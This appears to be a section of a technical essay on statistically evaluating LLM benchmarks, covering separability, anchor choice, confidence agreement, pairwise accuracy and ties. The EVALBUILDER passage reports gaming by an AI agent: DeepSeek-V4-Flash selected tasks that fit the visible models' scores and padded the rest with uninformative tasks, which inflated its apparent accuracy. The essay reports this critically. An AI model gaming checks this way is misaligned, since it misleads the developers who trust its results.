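The overlap rule is less strict when one interval is much narrower than the other. If s<sub>2</sub> is zero, the formula gives 1.96, the ordinary 5% threshold. This happens in practice because many benchmarks fix one model's score.

Arena-Hard-Auto's anchor, GPT-4-0314, scores 50 by definition. Every bootstrap round returns exactly 50, so LMSYS lists the model's score with margins of −0.0 and +0.0. The benchmark's measurement of GPT-4-0314 is still uncertain, but that uncertainty appears in the other models' intervals. If GPT-4-0314 happened to answer these prompts unusually badly, every other model's score would be too high.

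Claude 3 Sonnet scored 46.8, with an interval from 44.7 to 49.0. It counts as separated from GPT-4-0314 because its interval excludes GPT-4-0314's score of 50, which has no interval of its own. If that score had an interval of similar width, say from 47.8 to 52.2, the two intervals would overlap. Two other models with the same gap and intervals this wide would therefore not count as separated.

WizardArena fixes Llama-2-70B-Chat's rating at 1100, which has the same effect. Fixing a different model's rating would change the width of every interval, and possibly the separability, even with the same judgments.

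### Testing the difference directly

Bootstrapping the difference between two models avoids both problems:

1. In each bootstrap round, subtract one model's score from the other's.
2. Take the 95% interval of these differences.
3. Count the pair as separated if the interval excludes zero.

This gives an ordinary 5% test, and for Bradley–Terry ratings the result doesn't depend on which model has the fixed rating. But it requires the results of every round, and most papers publish only the final intervals.

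The method also takes advantage of the fact that models on an automatic benchmark answer the same prompts. A hard prompt tends to lower both scores, which makes each model's average more variable but has less effect on the difference between them. If the scores have a correlation of r across prompts and equal standard deviations s, the standard error of the difference over n prompts is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{n}}$$

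Suppose two models' average scores differ by five points on the same 500 prompts. Each model's scores range from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 45, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.8 points and a z of 1.8, so the difference isn't significant. A paired calculation, which accounts for the correlation, gives a standard error of 2.0 points and a significant z of 2.5.

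*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the score difference for each pair of models, along with its standard error and the correlation between their scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang showing that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than comparing averages. The gain will be smaller for models that succeed and fail on different prompts, because their scores are less correlated.

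### Testing many pairs at once

A leaderboard compares hundreds of pairs of models, so some will appear different by chance. If all 23 models in the running example were equally good, a 5% test would separate about 13 of the 253 pairs on average, and the overlap rule would separate one or two.

The Holm correction limits the probability of any false separation to 5%. It sorts the pairs by p-value, smallest first, and compares the smallest with 0.05/253, the next with 0.05/252, and so on. It stops at the first pair whose p-value is above its threshold and leaves that pair and all the rest undecided. This table applies three rules to the Chatbot Arena intervals, assuming independent errors for the two tests.

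| Rule | Separated pairs | Separability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% test for each pair | 238 | 94.1% |
| No overlap of 95% intervals | 225 | 88.9% |
| 5% test with Holm correction | 221 | 87.4% |

The overlap rule comes close to the corrected test here. Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, found the same on a benchmark of questions about Australian clinical rules, where answers are right or wrong and no voters or judge are involved. Of the 378 pairs formed by 28 models, the overlap rule separated 155, and McNemar's test with Holm correction separated 154. McNemar's test is a paired test that uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly and checks whether one model got significantly more of them right.

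The near match may be partly luck. Pairing makes a test more sensitive and the Holm correction makes it less sensitive, and on AusClinBench the two effects happened to cancel out. The Holm correction becomes stricter as the number of models grows, while the overlap rule stays the same. The overlap rule could therefore be too lenient for a leaderboard with hundreds of models, and it is needlessly strict for comparing just two.

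### What the intervals leave out

All these tests rely on the intervals or standard errors being right, but a bootstrap only accounts for variation in whatever it resamples.

A judge may give different verdicts when run again on the same answers. LMSYS judged GPT-3.5-Turbo-0125 three times with the judge's temperature set to zero and got scores of 23.05, 22.93 and 22.75. These scores differ by at most 0.30 points, while the interval is about 4.5 points wide, so this variation mattered little for that judge.

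A tested model's answers also vary from run to run, and a benchmark that stores one answer per prompt can't measure this. When Epstein ran one model twice under identical conditions, 2.8% of the results changed. AusClinBench's intervals don't include this variation.

Resampling the wrong unit can cause a larger error. Arena-Hard-Auto's 1,000 judgments per model come from 500 prompts, with two judgments on each. If the two judgments always matched, the second would add no information, and a bootstrap that drew judgments one at a time would give standard errors about 30% too small. Drawing prompts instead, and keeping both judgments for each, prevents this.

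The risk is greater for WizardArena, where each model meets 31 opponents on every prompt and uses the same answer against all of them, so one poor answer can lose many comparisons at once. If results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the true variance is 1 + 30 × 0.1 = 4 times what a bootstrap of single comparisons would give, and the intervals should be twice as wide. Doubling the margins in the running example would lower WizardArena's separability from 98.0% to 93.3%.

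Underestimates of this size are plausible. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for comparing models, notes that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for repeated samples of the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small, which means the correct values would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

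Using a limited number of bootstrap rounds adds a little noise to the intervals. With 100 rounds, the two or three most extreme results determine each end of the interval, so each end is uncertain by about a quarter of a standard error. This is enough to change whether two models count as separated when their intervals overlap by a single point, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on Chatbot Arena. Running a few thousand rounds takes little compute and removes most of this noise.

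Even a bootstrap of whole prompts assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter, so it can't show how the results would change with a different kind of prompt.

### High separability with the wrong order

Reversing every score on a benchmark would leave its separability unchanged.

Li and colleagues ran Arena-Hard-Auto with four different judges, and with two of them combined, on the same 20 models. The table also gives confidence agreement, which depends on whether the order matches the voters'.

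| Judge | Separability | Confidence agreement | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 87.4% | 90.9% | 93.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.7% | 66.7% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.1% | 84.8% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 81.6% | 65.6% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.5% | 91.5% | 96.5% |

Separability varied by less than six points across the four single judges, while confidence agreement varied by 25. Claude 3 Opus separated three more pairs than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its ranking matched human votes much less well, so choosing between the two by separability would have selected the worse judge.

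The choice of prompts had a similar effect. Li and colleagues made one benchmark from 250 high-quality prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and another from 250 WildChat prompts picked at random. With the random prompts, separability fell from 86.7% to 75.6% and confidence agreement from 88.6% to 36.4%.

More judgments raise separability even if the judge is biased. Suppose people like two models equally, but the judge prefers the first in 52% of comparisons because its answers are longer. After 500 independent comparisons, the 95% interval for the first model's win rate runs from 47.6% to 56.4%, which includes 50%, so the benchmark does not separate the models. After 10,000 comparisons, the interval runs from 51.0% to 53.0%, so the benchmark separates two models that people consider equal. Further judgments would narrow the interval without correcting the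 bias.

Some researchers nevertheless use separability as a measure of quality in its own right. *EffiEval* (2025), which selects small subsets of a benchmark's questions to save money, reports that its subsets separate models better than random ones do, and takes this as a sign of a stronger signal. But a subset could also separate models better by concentrating on one skill in which they differ greatly, so supporting the claim requires a separate check that the order is still right.

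### How the choice of anchor affects the ranking

Some anchors are much more informative than others about the models compared with them. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Arena-Hard 2.0, which has 500 difficult prompts and 250 creative writing prompts.

Five judges compared the answers of every possible pair of 22 models, which came to 866,250 comparisons. These were used to calculate the ranking that each judge would have produced with any of the 22 models as the anchor. Each of these rankings was then compared with the judge's ranking from all pairs and with Chatbot Arena's ratings from September 2025.

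With DeepSeek-v3 as judge, Kendall's τ with the human ranking averaged 0.48. It ranged from 0.32 with o3 as the anchor to 0.58 with Qwen3 32B. The published values fit 21 models rather than 22, which suggests that one was missing from the human comparison. If so, the benchmark reversed the human order of 71 of the 210 model pairs with o3 as the anchor and 44 with Qwen3 32B.

| Judge | τ with humans, all pairs compared | Average over anchors | Worst anchor | Best anchor |
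|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

o3 was the worst anchor for all five judges. DeepSeek-v3 also ranked it as the strongest model, preferring its answer to every other model's on about 500 of the 750 prompts. If o3 beats both model A and model B on a prompt by a similar margin, the result doesn't show which of the two is better. A very weak anchor also separates models poorly, because nearly every model beats it. Anchors in the middle of the ranking best reproduced the judge's own full ranking, with τ reaching 0.96 for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 0.82 for o3. The pattern also appeared on AlpacaEval's prompts, where τ with the full ranking ranged from 0.60 to 0.96 across 11 anchors.

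A typical change of anchor matters somewhat less than a typical change of judge, although choosing the strongest model as the anchor is clearly a mistake. The standard deviation was between 0.04 and 0.07 across anchors, depending on the judge, and 0.07 across judges. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the anchor matters about as much as the judge, based on the gap between the best and worst choices. The standard deviation is a fairer comparison because a gap between extremes tends to be larger among 22 anchors than among five judges.

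The choice of anchor doesn't explain why these correlations are so far below the τ of 0.80 that Li and colleagues found in 2024, because comparing all pairs of models without an anchor gave at most 0.51. The models, prompts and judges had all changed since that study. The human ratings may also have included style control, while the judges' scores did not.

### Informative prompts

To measure how useful an anchor is, Don-Yehiya and colleagues count how often it distinguishes the other models. A prompt is informative about models a and b if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor, on a five-step scale from clear loss to clear win. With N prompts and M models, the anchor's informativeness is

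$$I = \frac{1}{N\binom{M}{2}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{a<b}\mathbf{1}\left[v_{i,a}\neq v_{i,b}\right]$$

where v<sub>i,a</sub> is the verdict on model a's answer to prompt i. The sum counts the informative cases over all prompts and pairs.

With DeepSeek-v3 as judge, informativeness ranged from 45% for o3 to 61% for o3 Mini, so even the best anchor gave no information about a typical pair of models on 39% of prompts. If verdicts were only wins and losses, and the judge ranked the answers to each prompt consistently, informativeness could not exceed about 50%. It would reach that limit when the anchor's answer beat half the models and lost to the other half, because about half of all pairs would then have different verdicts. The five-step scale allows higher values because a clear win and a slight win count as different verdicts.

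More informative anchors reproduced the judge's full ranking better, and informativeness accounted for 59% of the variation in τ. The link with human votes is weaker. From the published figures, informativeness correlates at 0.64 with the human τ across the 22 anchors, but at only 0.38 without o3. Qwen3 235B was the third-worst anchor for reproducing DeepSeek-v3's own ranking but the second-best for matching Chatbot Arena. Informativeness has the same limitation as separability because it shows how efficiently an anchor reveals the judge's preferences, which may differ from people's.

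Checking an anchor in advance takes few comparisons. Estimates from ten prompts and as few as three models correlated with the full results at 0.86 or higher. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend such a trial before a full run. When there are only three models, they advise comparing all pairs, since that takes no more comparisons than using an outside anchor. The right anchor also changes as models improve. A model from the middle of a general leaderboard would lose almost every comparison on a test of only the strongest models.

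### How many prompts a benchmark needs

A power calculation works out how much data a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the sign test, which discards prompts where two models have the same verdict against the anchor and counts which model did better on the rest. If the better model wins a share p of the informative prompts, the number of these prompts needed is

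$$n = \left(\frac{0.5\,z_\alpha + z_\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, z<sub>α</sub> is 1.645 and z<sub>β</sub> is 0.842. With p = 0.55, n is 617. Dividing n by the anchor's informativeness gives the total number of prompts.

| Share of informative prompts won | Informative prompts needed | All prompts, o3 Mini as anchor | All prompts, o3 as anchor |
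|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are therefore too few to detect a 55% win rate reliably. By the same formula, they are enough to detect a slightly higher win rate, about 56% with o3 Mini as the anchor and 57% with o3. Detecting half the lead over 50% requires about four times as many prompts.

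A one-sided test is suitable for checking whether a new version of a model is better than an old one. For a leaderboard, where either model might be ahead, a two-sided test is more appropriate. It needs 783 informative prompts for the same 55% win rate, or about 1,280 prompts in total with the best anchor. These figures apply to a single pair of models, and correcting for tests of hundreds of pairs would raise them.

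The sign test ignores the size of each difference. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives more weight to a prompt where one model clearly beat the anchor and the other clearly lost than to one where they were a single step apart. In a simulation based on the real judgments, it needed 930 prompts at an average informativeness of 54%, compared with 1,143 for the sign test. However, adding prompts did not make up for a bad anchor. At about 600 prompts, rankings from the average anchor matched human votes almost as well as the all-pairs ranking did, but the ranking with o3 as the anchor still matched them far less well.

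### Other measures of separation

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, propose a discriminability score that doesn't use confidence intervals. For a benchmark whose model scores have mean s̄ and standard deviation σ, it is

$$DS = \frac{\sigma}{\bar s}\,\sqrt{\text{share of pairs more than 0.02 apart}}$$

The scores are accuracies between 0 and 1, so 0.02 means two percentage points. Qian and colleagues calculated DS for 15 benchmarks with checkable answers, using 11 models. They suggest that a DS above 0.4 indicates good discrimination and a DS below 0.2 indicates very little.

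| Benchmark | Subject | Range of model scores | Discriminability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 0–53% | 0.74 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 11–32% | 0.31 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 49–87% | 0.16 |
| ARC | Science questions | 56–95% | 0.11 |

The discriminability score is easy to calculate from a published leaderboard, but it can be misleading. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points and any difference between two models passes the two-point threshold. A model that solves half the problems has a 95% confidence interval of about ±18 points. Separability would account for this uncertainty, but the discriminability score does not adjust for the number of problems.

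Dividing by the mean also favours hard tests, because their mean scores are low. IFBench has almost twice the discriminability score of MATH-500, although its scores span 21 points and MATH-500's span 38. The measure also doesn't work for Bradley–Terry ratings, because their absolute level, and therefore their mean, is arbitrary.

The same paper measures stability, which comes closer to the purpose of separability. It draws 100 random samples of a benchmark's questions, ranks the models on each sample, and averages Kendall's τ over all pairs of these rankings:

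$$\text{Stability} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\tau(r_i,r_j)$$

K is the number of samples and r<sub>i</sub> is the ranking from sample i. Stability doesn't require a rule about overlapping intervals, and it depends on the number of questions in each sample. A benchmark with a consistent bias can score highly on stability, as it can on separability.

Qian and colleagues raised average stability from 0.59 to 0.69 by keeping only about 35% of the questions. They kept questions that separated models well and that larger models rarely got wrong when smaller models from the same family got them right. Removing results that contradict an expected order makes a ranking more stable even if that order is wrong, so the gain doesn't show that the shorter benchmarks rank models more accurately.

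## Counting agreement on the pairs of models that humans separate

Confidence agreement scores a benchmark on the pairs of models that the human ranking separates. A pair counts as +1 if the benchmark separates the two models in the same order, −1 if it separates them in the opposite order, and 0 if it cannot separate them. Confidence agreement is the average over these pairs, which papers usually print as a percentage.

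Each pair the benchmark orders wrongly cancels one it orders correctly, so a benchmark that separates all the pairs and orders 90% of them correctly and 10% wrongly has an agreement of 80%, not 90%.

### Two definitions in circulation

Two published versions of the measure average over different pairs of models. In the April 2024 blog post, LMSYS averaged over the pairs that the human ranking separates. In the later paper, Li and colleagues describe an average over all pairs, where a pair scores 0 if either ranking fails to separate it.

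The paper's own numbers rule out its definition. In an average over all pairs, only pairs that both rankings separate can contribute anything other than 0. If the human ranking has separability s<sub>H</sub> and the benchmark has separability s<sub>B</sub>, then

$$S_{\text{all}} \le \min(s_H, s_B)$$

The paper's confidence agreement figures for Arena-Hard-Auto (90.9%) and MT-Bench (26.6%) make sense only if the average leaves out pairs that the voters didn't separate, as in the blog post. An average over all pairs couldn't exceed Chatbot Arena's separability, which was 85.8% on the paper's 20 models, or the benchmark's own separability, which was 22.6% for MT-Bench.

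The all-pairs score is the blog post's score multiplied by s<sub>H</sub>. The blog post's version is better for checking a benchmark, because over all pairs even a perfect copy of the human ranking would score only 85.8% here. It would lose the other 14 points because there are too few votes.

### The score on the running example

Chatbot Arena's votes separate 225 of the 253 pairs in the running example. WizardArena separates all 225 as well, and puts 224 of them in the voters' order. The exception is Llama-2-70B-Chat and Nous-Hermes-2-Mixtral-DPO. Voters rated Llama 19 points higher, and WizardArena rated it 14 points lower. The score is

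$$\frac{224 - 1}{225} = 99.11\%$$

which is the figure that Luo and colleagues published. Over all 253 pairs it would be 88.1%.

The score also depends on which ranking is the reference. If WizardArena were the reference and Chatbot Arena the ranking under test, the score would be 223/248, or 89.9%, because 23 of the pairs that WizardArena separates are undecided in the Chatbot Arena votes. Agreement over all pairs would be 88.1% either way.

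Luo and colleagues also scored the two halves of their prompt set separately. Counting the pairs from the intervals they printed reproduces all three published scores:

| WizardArena prompts | Same order | Not separated | Opposite order | Confidence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 varied prompts | 221 | 2 | 2 | 97.33% |
| 1,000 hard prompts | 222 | 2 | 1 | 98.22% |
| All 2,000 | 224 | 0 | 1 | 99.11% |

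One of the two errors on the varied prompts is doubtful. Nous-Hermes-2-Mixtral-DPO's interval starts at 1101, and Llama-2-70B-Chat's rating is fixed at 1100 with no interval. If Llama's rating had an interval of ordinary width, this pair would score 0 instead of −1.

The score also depends on the intervals being right. If results on the same prompt are correlated, doubling WizardArena's margins would be reasonable. That would leave seven of the 225 pairs undecided and lower the score on all 2,000 prompts to 96.0%.

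### Coverage and accuracy

A benchmark can lose points either by failing to separate models or by separating them in the wrong order. Let c, the coverage, be the share of human-separated pairs that the benchmark also separates. Let a, the accuracy, be the share of those pairs that it puts in the human order. The benchmark then scores +1 on a share ac of the pairs and −1 on a share (1 − a)c, so

$$S = ac - (1-a)c = c\,(2a-1)$$

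Two very different benchmarks can have the same score. Suppose people separate 100 pairs of models:

| Benchmark | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Coverage | Accuracy | Confidence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Overconfident | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 80% | 60% |

A developer can trust the cautious benchmark whenever it ranks one model above another, and adding prompts may let it rank some of the undecided pairs. The overconfident benchmark is wrong one time in five, and its results don't show which answers are wrong. Adding more prompts of the same kind would only narrow the intervals around the wrong scores.

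In confidence agreement, one wrong verdict cancels one right verdict. If a wrong verdict does L times as much harm as a right one does good, the score becomes c(a − L(1 − a)). With L = 3, the cautious benchmark still scores 60%, but the overconfident one falls to 20%.

The same thing happened, on a smaller scale, when Luo and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 17 of the models in place of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Voters separate 121 pairs of these models. By the published intervals, the Llama judge got 120 right and one wrong, while GPT-4 got 119 right and left two undecided. Both score 119/121, or 98.3%. The Llama judge again misordered Llama-2-70B-Chat and Nous-Hermes-2-Mixtral-DPO, which GPT-4 put in the voters' order.

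### Recovering the errors from published figures

Papers rarely report coverage and accuracy, but a reader can sometimes work them out. If the human ranking separates every pair, coverage equals the benchmark's separability. Chatbot Arena separated all 45 pairs of the ten models that Raju and colleagues used. The two definitions of confidence agreement also give the same value for these models.

| Benchmark | Separability | Confidence agreement | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
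|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific set by Raju and colleagues | 84.4% | 84.4% | 38 | 0 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 80.0% | 75.5% | 35 | 1 | 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 73.3% | 64.4% | 31 | 2 | 12 |

Arena-Hard-Auto's 75.5%, for example, is 34/45. It separated 36 pairs, so it must have got 35 right and one wrong. Most of the 20-percentage-point gap between AlpacaEval and the new benchmark comes from undecided pairs. A wrong verdict loses two points and an undecided pair loses one, so AlpacaEval's two errors account for four of the 16 points (out of 45) that it lost.

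The published figures bound the number of errors even when the human ranking leaves some pairs undecided. With Claude 3 Opus as judge, Arena-Hard-Auto separated 159 of 190 pairs, but its agreement was 66.7%. Voters separated 163 pairs, so both rankings separated at least 159 + 163 − 190 = 132 of the same pairs. An agreement of 66.7% on 163 pairs means about 109 more right verdicts than wrong ones. The judge therefore made at least (132 − 109)/2 ≈ 12 confident errors and at most (159 − 109)/2 = 25. By the same reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo, whose agreement was 90.9%, made at most seven.

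### Why MT-Bench scored so low

MT-Bench had a Spearman's ρ of 89.9% with Chatbot Arena and a confidence agreement of 26.6%. The benchmark almost never confidently contradicted people, so the low confidence agreement does not mean that it contradicted them on most pairs.

MT-Bench separated only 43 of the 190 pairs. A benchmark that separates so few cannot score above 43/163, or 26.4%, on agreement, even if it ranks all 20 models in the voters' order. The reported score is slightly above this limit, which suggests that the human intervals used for agreement differed slightly from those used for separability. Each wrong verdict in place of a right one would have lowered the score by 1.2 points, so a score this close to the limit means that nearly all the missing points come from wide intervals.

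More questions would narrow the intervals, but they wouldn't necessarily bring the score close to 100%. MT-Bench's average scores put 34 pairs in the opposite order to the human ratings, and nearly all of these must be among the 147 pairs that MT-Bench couldn't separate. With narrower intervals, it would probably separate some of them with confidence in the wrong order.

The text of the paper by Li and colleagues gives MT-Bench's agreement as 22.6%, but that is its separability, and the correct figure is in the paper's table. LMSYS had made the same mistake in the blog post. Its text says that MT-Bench's agreement "drops from 91.3% to 22.6%" when confidence intervals are taken into account, while its table gives 26.1%. The 91.3% is a Spearman correlation, so the quoted drop compares numbers on two different scales.

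MT-Bench's agreement rose to 30.3% when Li and colleagues switched to the human ranking for style-controlled hard prompts, although its own scores and intervals had not changed. MT-Bench separated only 43 pairs, so it could reach 30.3% only if voters separated no more than 142. The other scores against this ranking also fit 142 pairs exactly, including Arena-Hard-Auto's 98.6% (140/142). A human ranking based on fewer votes separates fewer pairs, and these tend to be the easy ones. A noisier reference can therefore raise a benchmark's confidence agreement, whereas it would normally lower a correlation. Papers should report the number of human-separated pairs along with the score.

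### What is wrong with WizardArena's average

Luo and colleagues report a headline "consistency" of 98.79%, which is the average of Spearman's ρ (99.23%), confidence agreement (99.11%) and differentiation, or separability (98.02%). The next table compares it with the averages they calculated for other benchmarks and with those of two hypothetical benchmarks.

| Benchmark | ρ | Confidence agreement | Differentiation | Average |
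|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardArena | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Exact copy of Chatbot Arena's ratings and intervals | 100% | 100% | 88.9% | 96.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 90.4% | 80.9% | 92.3% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 79.4% | 26.0% | 23.5% | 43.0% |
| Random order with WizardArena's differentiation | 0% | 0% | 98.0% | 32.7% |

By this measure, Chatbot Arena agrees with itself less than WizardArena agrees with it. A benchmark that ranks models at random but with narrow confidence intervals scores almost a third of the maximum, within about ten points of MT-Bench. Differentiation causes both problems because it doesn't involve human votes.

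Narrow intervals also count twice in the average, because they raise both the coverage part of confidence agreement and the differentiation score. WizardArena leads MT-Bench by 55.84 points on the average, but only 6.6 of those points come from ρ, so the three component scores are much more informative than their average.

The paper also reports WizardArena's lead inconsistently. The introduction puts it at 8.58 points over Arena-Hard-Auto and 35.23 over MT-Bench, while the results give 10.91 and 55.84. The scores in the table support the larger figures.

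### Has anyone replicated these scores?

No independent replication of WizardArena's result appears to exist. The counts above confirm the arithmetic, but they use the ratings that its developers published. Arena-Hard-Auto has had more scrutiny, and its published confidence agreement varies widely:

| Source | Models | Confidence agreement |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 20 | 89.1% |
| Li and colleagues | 20 | 90.9% |
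| Li and colleagues, one judgment per prompt | 20 | 84.2% |
| Li and colleagues, half of the models | 10 | 88.4% |
| Luo and colleagues | Not stated | 80.9% |
| Raju and colleagues | 10 | 75.5% |

The two lowest figures come from papers in which other teams introduced a competitor to the benchmark. The choice of models could explain much of the difference. Luo and colleagues list Arena-Hard-Auto scores and intervals for 12 models in the running example. Voters separate 63 pairs of these models. Arena-Hard-Auto orders 54 of those pairs the same way, reverses four and leaves five undecided, for an agreement of 79.4%, close to the published 80.9%.

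All four errors involve a model whose version is uncertain. Three involve GPT-3.5-Turbo, which the paper labels inconsistently. The fourth involves Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, whose score of 12.6 is what LMSYS lists for version 0.2. Without these two models, Arena-Hard-Auto gets 40 pairs right and leaves two undecided, so its agreement rises to 95.2%. A good part of WizardArena's lead may come from matching the wrong versions of two models.

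The newer Arena-Hard 2.0 matched human votes much less closely in the 2026 tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. They didn't report confidence agreement, so it isn't clear how many of the reversed pairs the voters had separated.

### Pairwise accuracy in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation faced a similar problem earlier. They use automatic metrics to score translations and need to know whether a metric picks the same system as human raters. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, proposed a simpler statistic, pairwise accuracy:

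$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs that the metric and people put in the same order}}{\text{all pairs of systems}}$$

Without ties, pairwise accuracy is (1 + τ)/2. On the 20 models that Li and colleagues evaluated, it is 90% for Arena-Hard-Auto and 82% for MT-Bench. MT-Bench scores far higher here than on confidence agreement because pairwise accuracy gives full credit for a correct order even when the confidence intervals overlap.

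Kocmi and colleagues tested 12 metrics on 2.3 million human ratings of 4,380 translation systems at Microsoft. Bilingual raters scored translations from 0 to 100, and the two systems in each pair were scored on the same sentences. Most pairs came from real decisions, such as whether to replace the best current system with a new candidate. The table shows accuracy on all pairs and on pairs where the human scores differed significantly. BLEU, the standard metric for many years, counts short word sequences shared with a reference translation. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings.

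| Pairs of systems | Number | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 83.4% | 74.6% |
| Human difference significant at 5% | 1,717 | 96.5% | 88.2% |
| Significant at 1% | 1,420 | 98.7% | 91.7% |
| Significant at 0.1% | 1,176 | 99.2% | 94.6% |
| Significant at 5% but not at 0.1% | 541 | 90.6% | 74.3% |

Accuracy rises as the test for human differences gets stricter, because the remaining pairs are easier. The last row is the hardest fair test, because people can only just tell these systems apart. COMET leads BLEU by 16 points there, but by only 5 on the pairs with the clearest differences. *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, a 2024 follow-up, applied the same statistic to a much larger private dataset.

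The figures also show that pairs without a significant human difference still contain some information. The first two rows imply that COMET matched the human order on about 70% of those pairs and BLEU on about 60%. If the human ratings of these pairs were pure noise, both would be near 50%. Confidence agreement discards this information, so it is safer to report it alongside accuracy on all pairs than to report only one of them.

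*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) notes that a metric can mislead by accepting a difference between systems that is not significant in human judgments, or by rejecting one that is. Confidence agreement does not penalize a benchmark for accepting a difference that human judgments do not establish, so the 23 extra pairs that WizardArena separates do not affect its score. Some of those separations may be correct, but a benchmark that declared a winner between equally good models would also go unpenalized.

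### How to count ties

A version of accuracy that rewards correct ties would detect this kind of overconfidence. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, define it as

$$acc_{eq} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

where C is the number of pairs in the same order and T<sub>hm</sub> is the number tied in both the human scores and the metric. In their example, people give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric swaps the last two scores and gets everything else right, while another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, missing all six ties. Kendall's τ-b is almost the same for both (0.78 and 0.77), but acc<sub>eq</sub> is 0.93 for the first metric and 0.60 for the second.

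Deutsch and colleagues designed acc<sub>eq</sub> for single translations, because whole systems rarely have exactly equal scores. For models, overlapping intervals can count as ties. WizardArena and Chatbot Arena put 224 pairs in the same order and both leave five undecided, so acc<sub>eq</sub> is 229/253, or 90.5%. An exact copy of Chatbot Arena would score 100%. However, this method treats every overlap in the human ranking as a real tie, although many overlaps would disappear with more votes. It is most useful when the human ranking has enough votes that an overlap implies a small difference.

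Many papers leave ties out. *AutoDesign* (2026) compares PosterBench, an automatic scorer of posters, with 933 pairwise judgments by volunteers. It excludes the 14 comparisons where PosterBench gave both posters the same score. On the rest, agreement rose from 51.9% when the scores were at most three points apart to 74.4% when they were at least 20 apart. Fourteen ties are too few to matter much, but this rule would favor a scorer that gave equal scores to many of the hard pairs.

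*EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) uses a stricter rule. It excludes pairs that tie in the reference, but counts a tie on the benchmark as an error if the reference has a winner. The paper tests whether AI agents can build a cheap benchmark that reproduces an expensive one. The references are SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, two sets of coding and command-line tasks, rather than human preferences. Each agent had up to 16 hours to write about 50 tasks and a program to score the answers. It could see the results of seven models, and the final test added three that it had not seen.

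On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7's benchmark had the highest pairwise accuracy, 68.9% (31 of 45 pairs). A random ordering of the ten models would do at least that well about 8% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4's benchmark had the highest accuracy, 61.9% (26 of the 42 pairs not tied in the reference), and Claude's had 59.5% (25 pairs). But Claude's benchmark gave all three unseen models the same score and so lost three pairs to ties. Half credit for those ties would raise its accuracy to 63.1%, which would put it first unless GPT-5.4's benchmark also had ties. Claude's benchmark already had the higher Spearman's ρ, 0.59 against 0.29.

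While building its benchmark for SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked nine tasks on which the scores of the seven visible models matched the reference. It added 31 tasks on which those models all scored the same, to reach the required minimum of 40. Pairwise accuracy on the visible models reached 90%, but fell to 55% when Zhu and colleagues tested the final version with fresh answers. In the same test, accuracy was 32% on pairs that included an unseen model.

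Human developers can overfit in the same way if they adjust prompts or a judge while watching the agreement score. A convincing replication of WizardArena would choose its prompts and judge in advance and then, without changing them, measure agreement on models released afterwards.

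## Scoring the benchmark's confidence as a forecast

Confidence agreement gives a pair of models a score of 0 whenever the benchmark fails to separate them, whether it narrowly missed or gave no indication of which was better. The Brier score distinguishes these cases by treating the benchmark's confidence as a forecast: for each pair, the probability that people rank one model above the other. The loss grows as that probability gets further from what the human ranking shows. LMSYS argued that this matches how developers use benchmarks, which is to predict cheaply how a model would do after many human votes.

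### From bootstrap to probability

Li and colleagues take the probabilities from the bootstrap. Across the resampling rounds, model i's score has a mean μ<sub>i</sub> and a variance σ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>. If the scores are roughly normal and their errors independent, the forecast that model i is better than model j is

$$P_{ij} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

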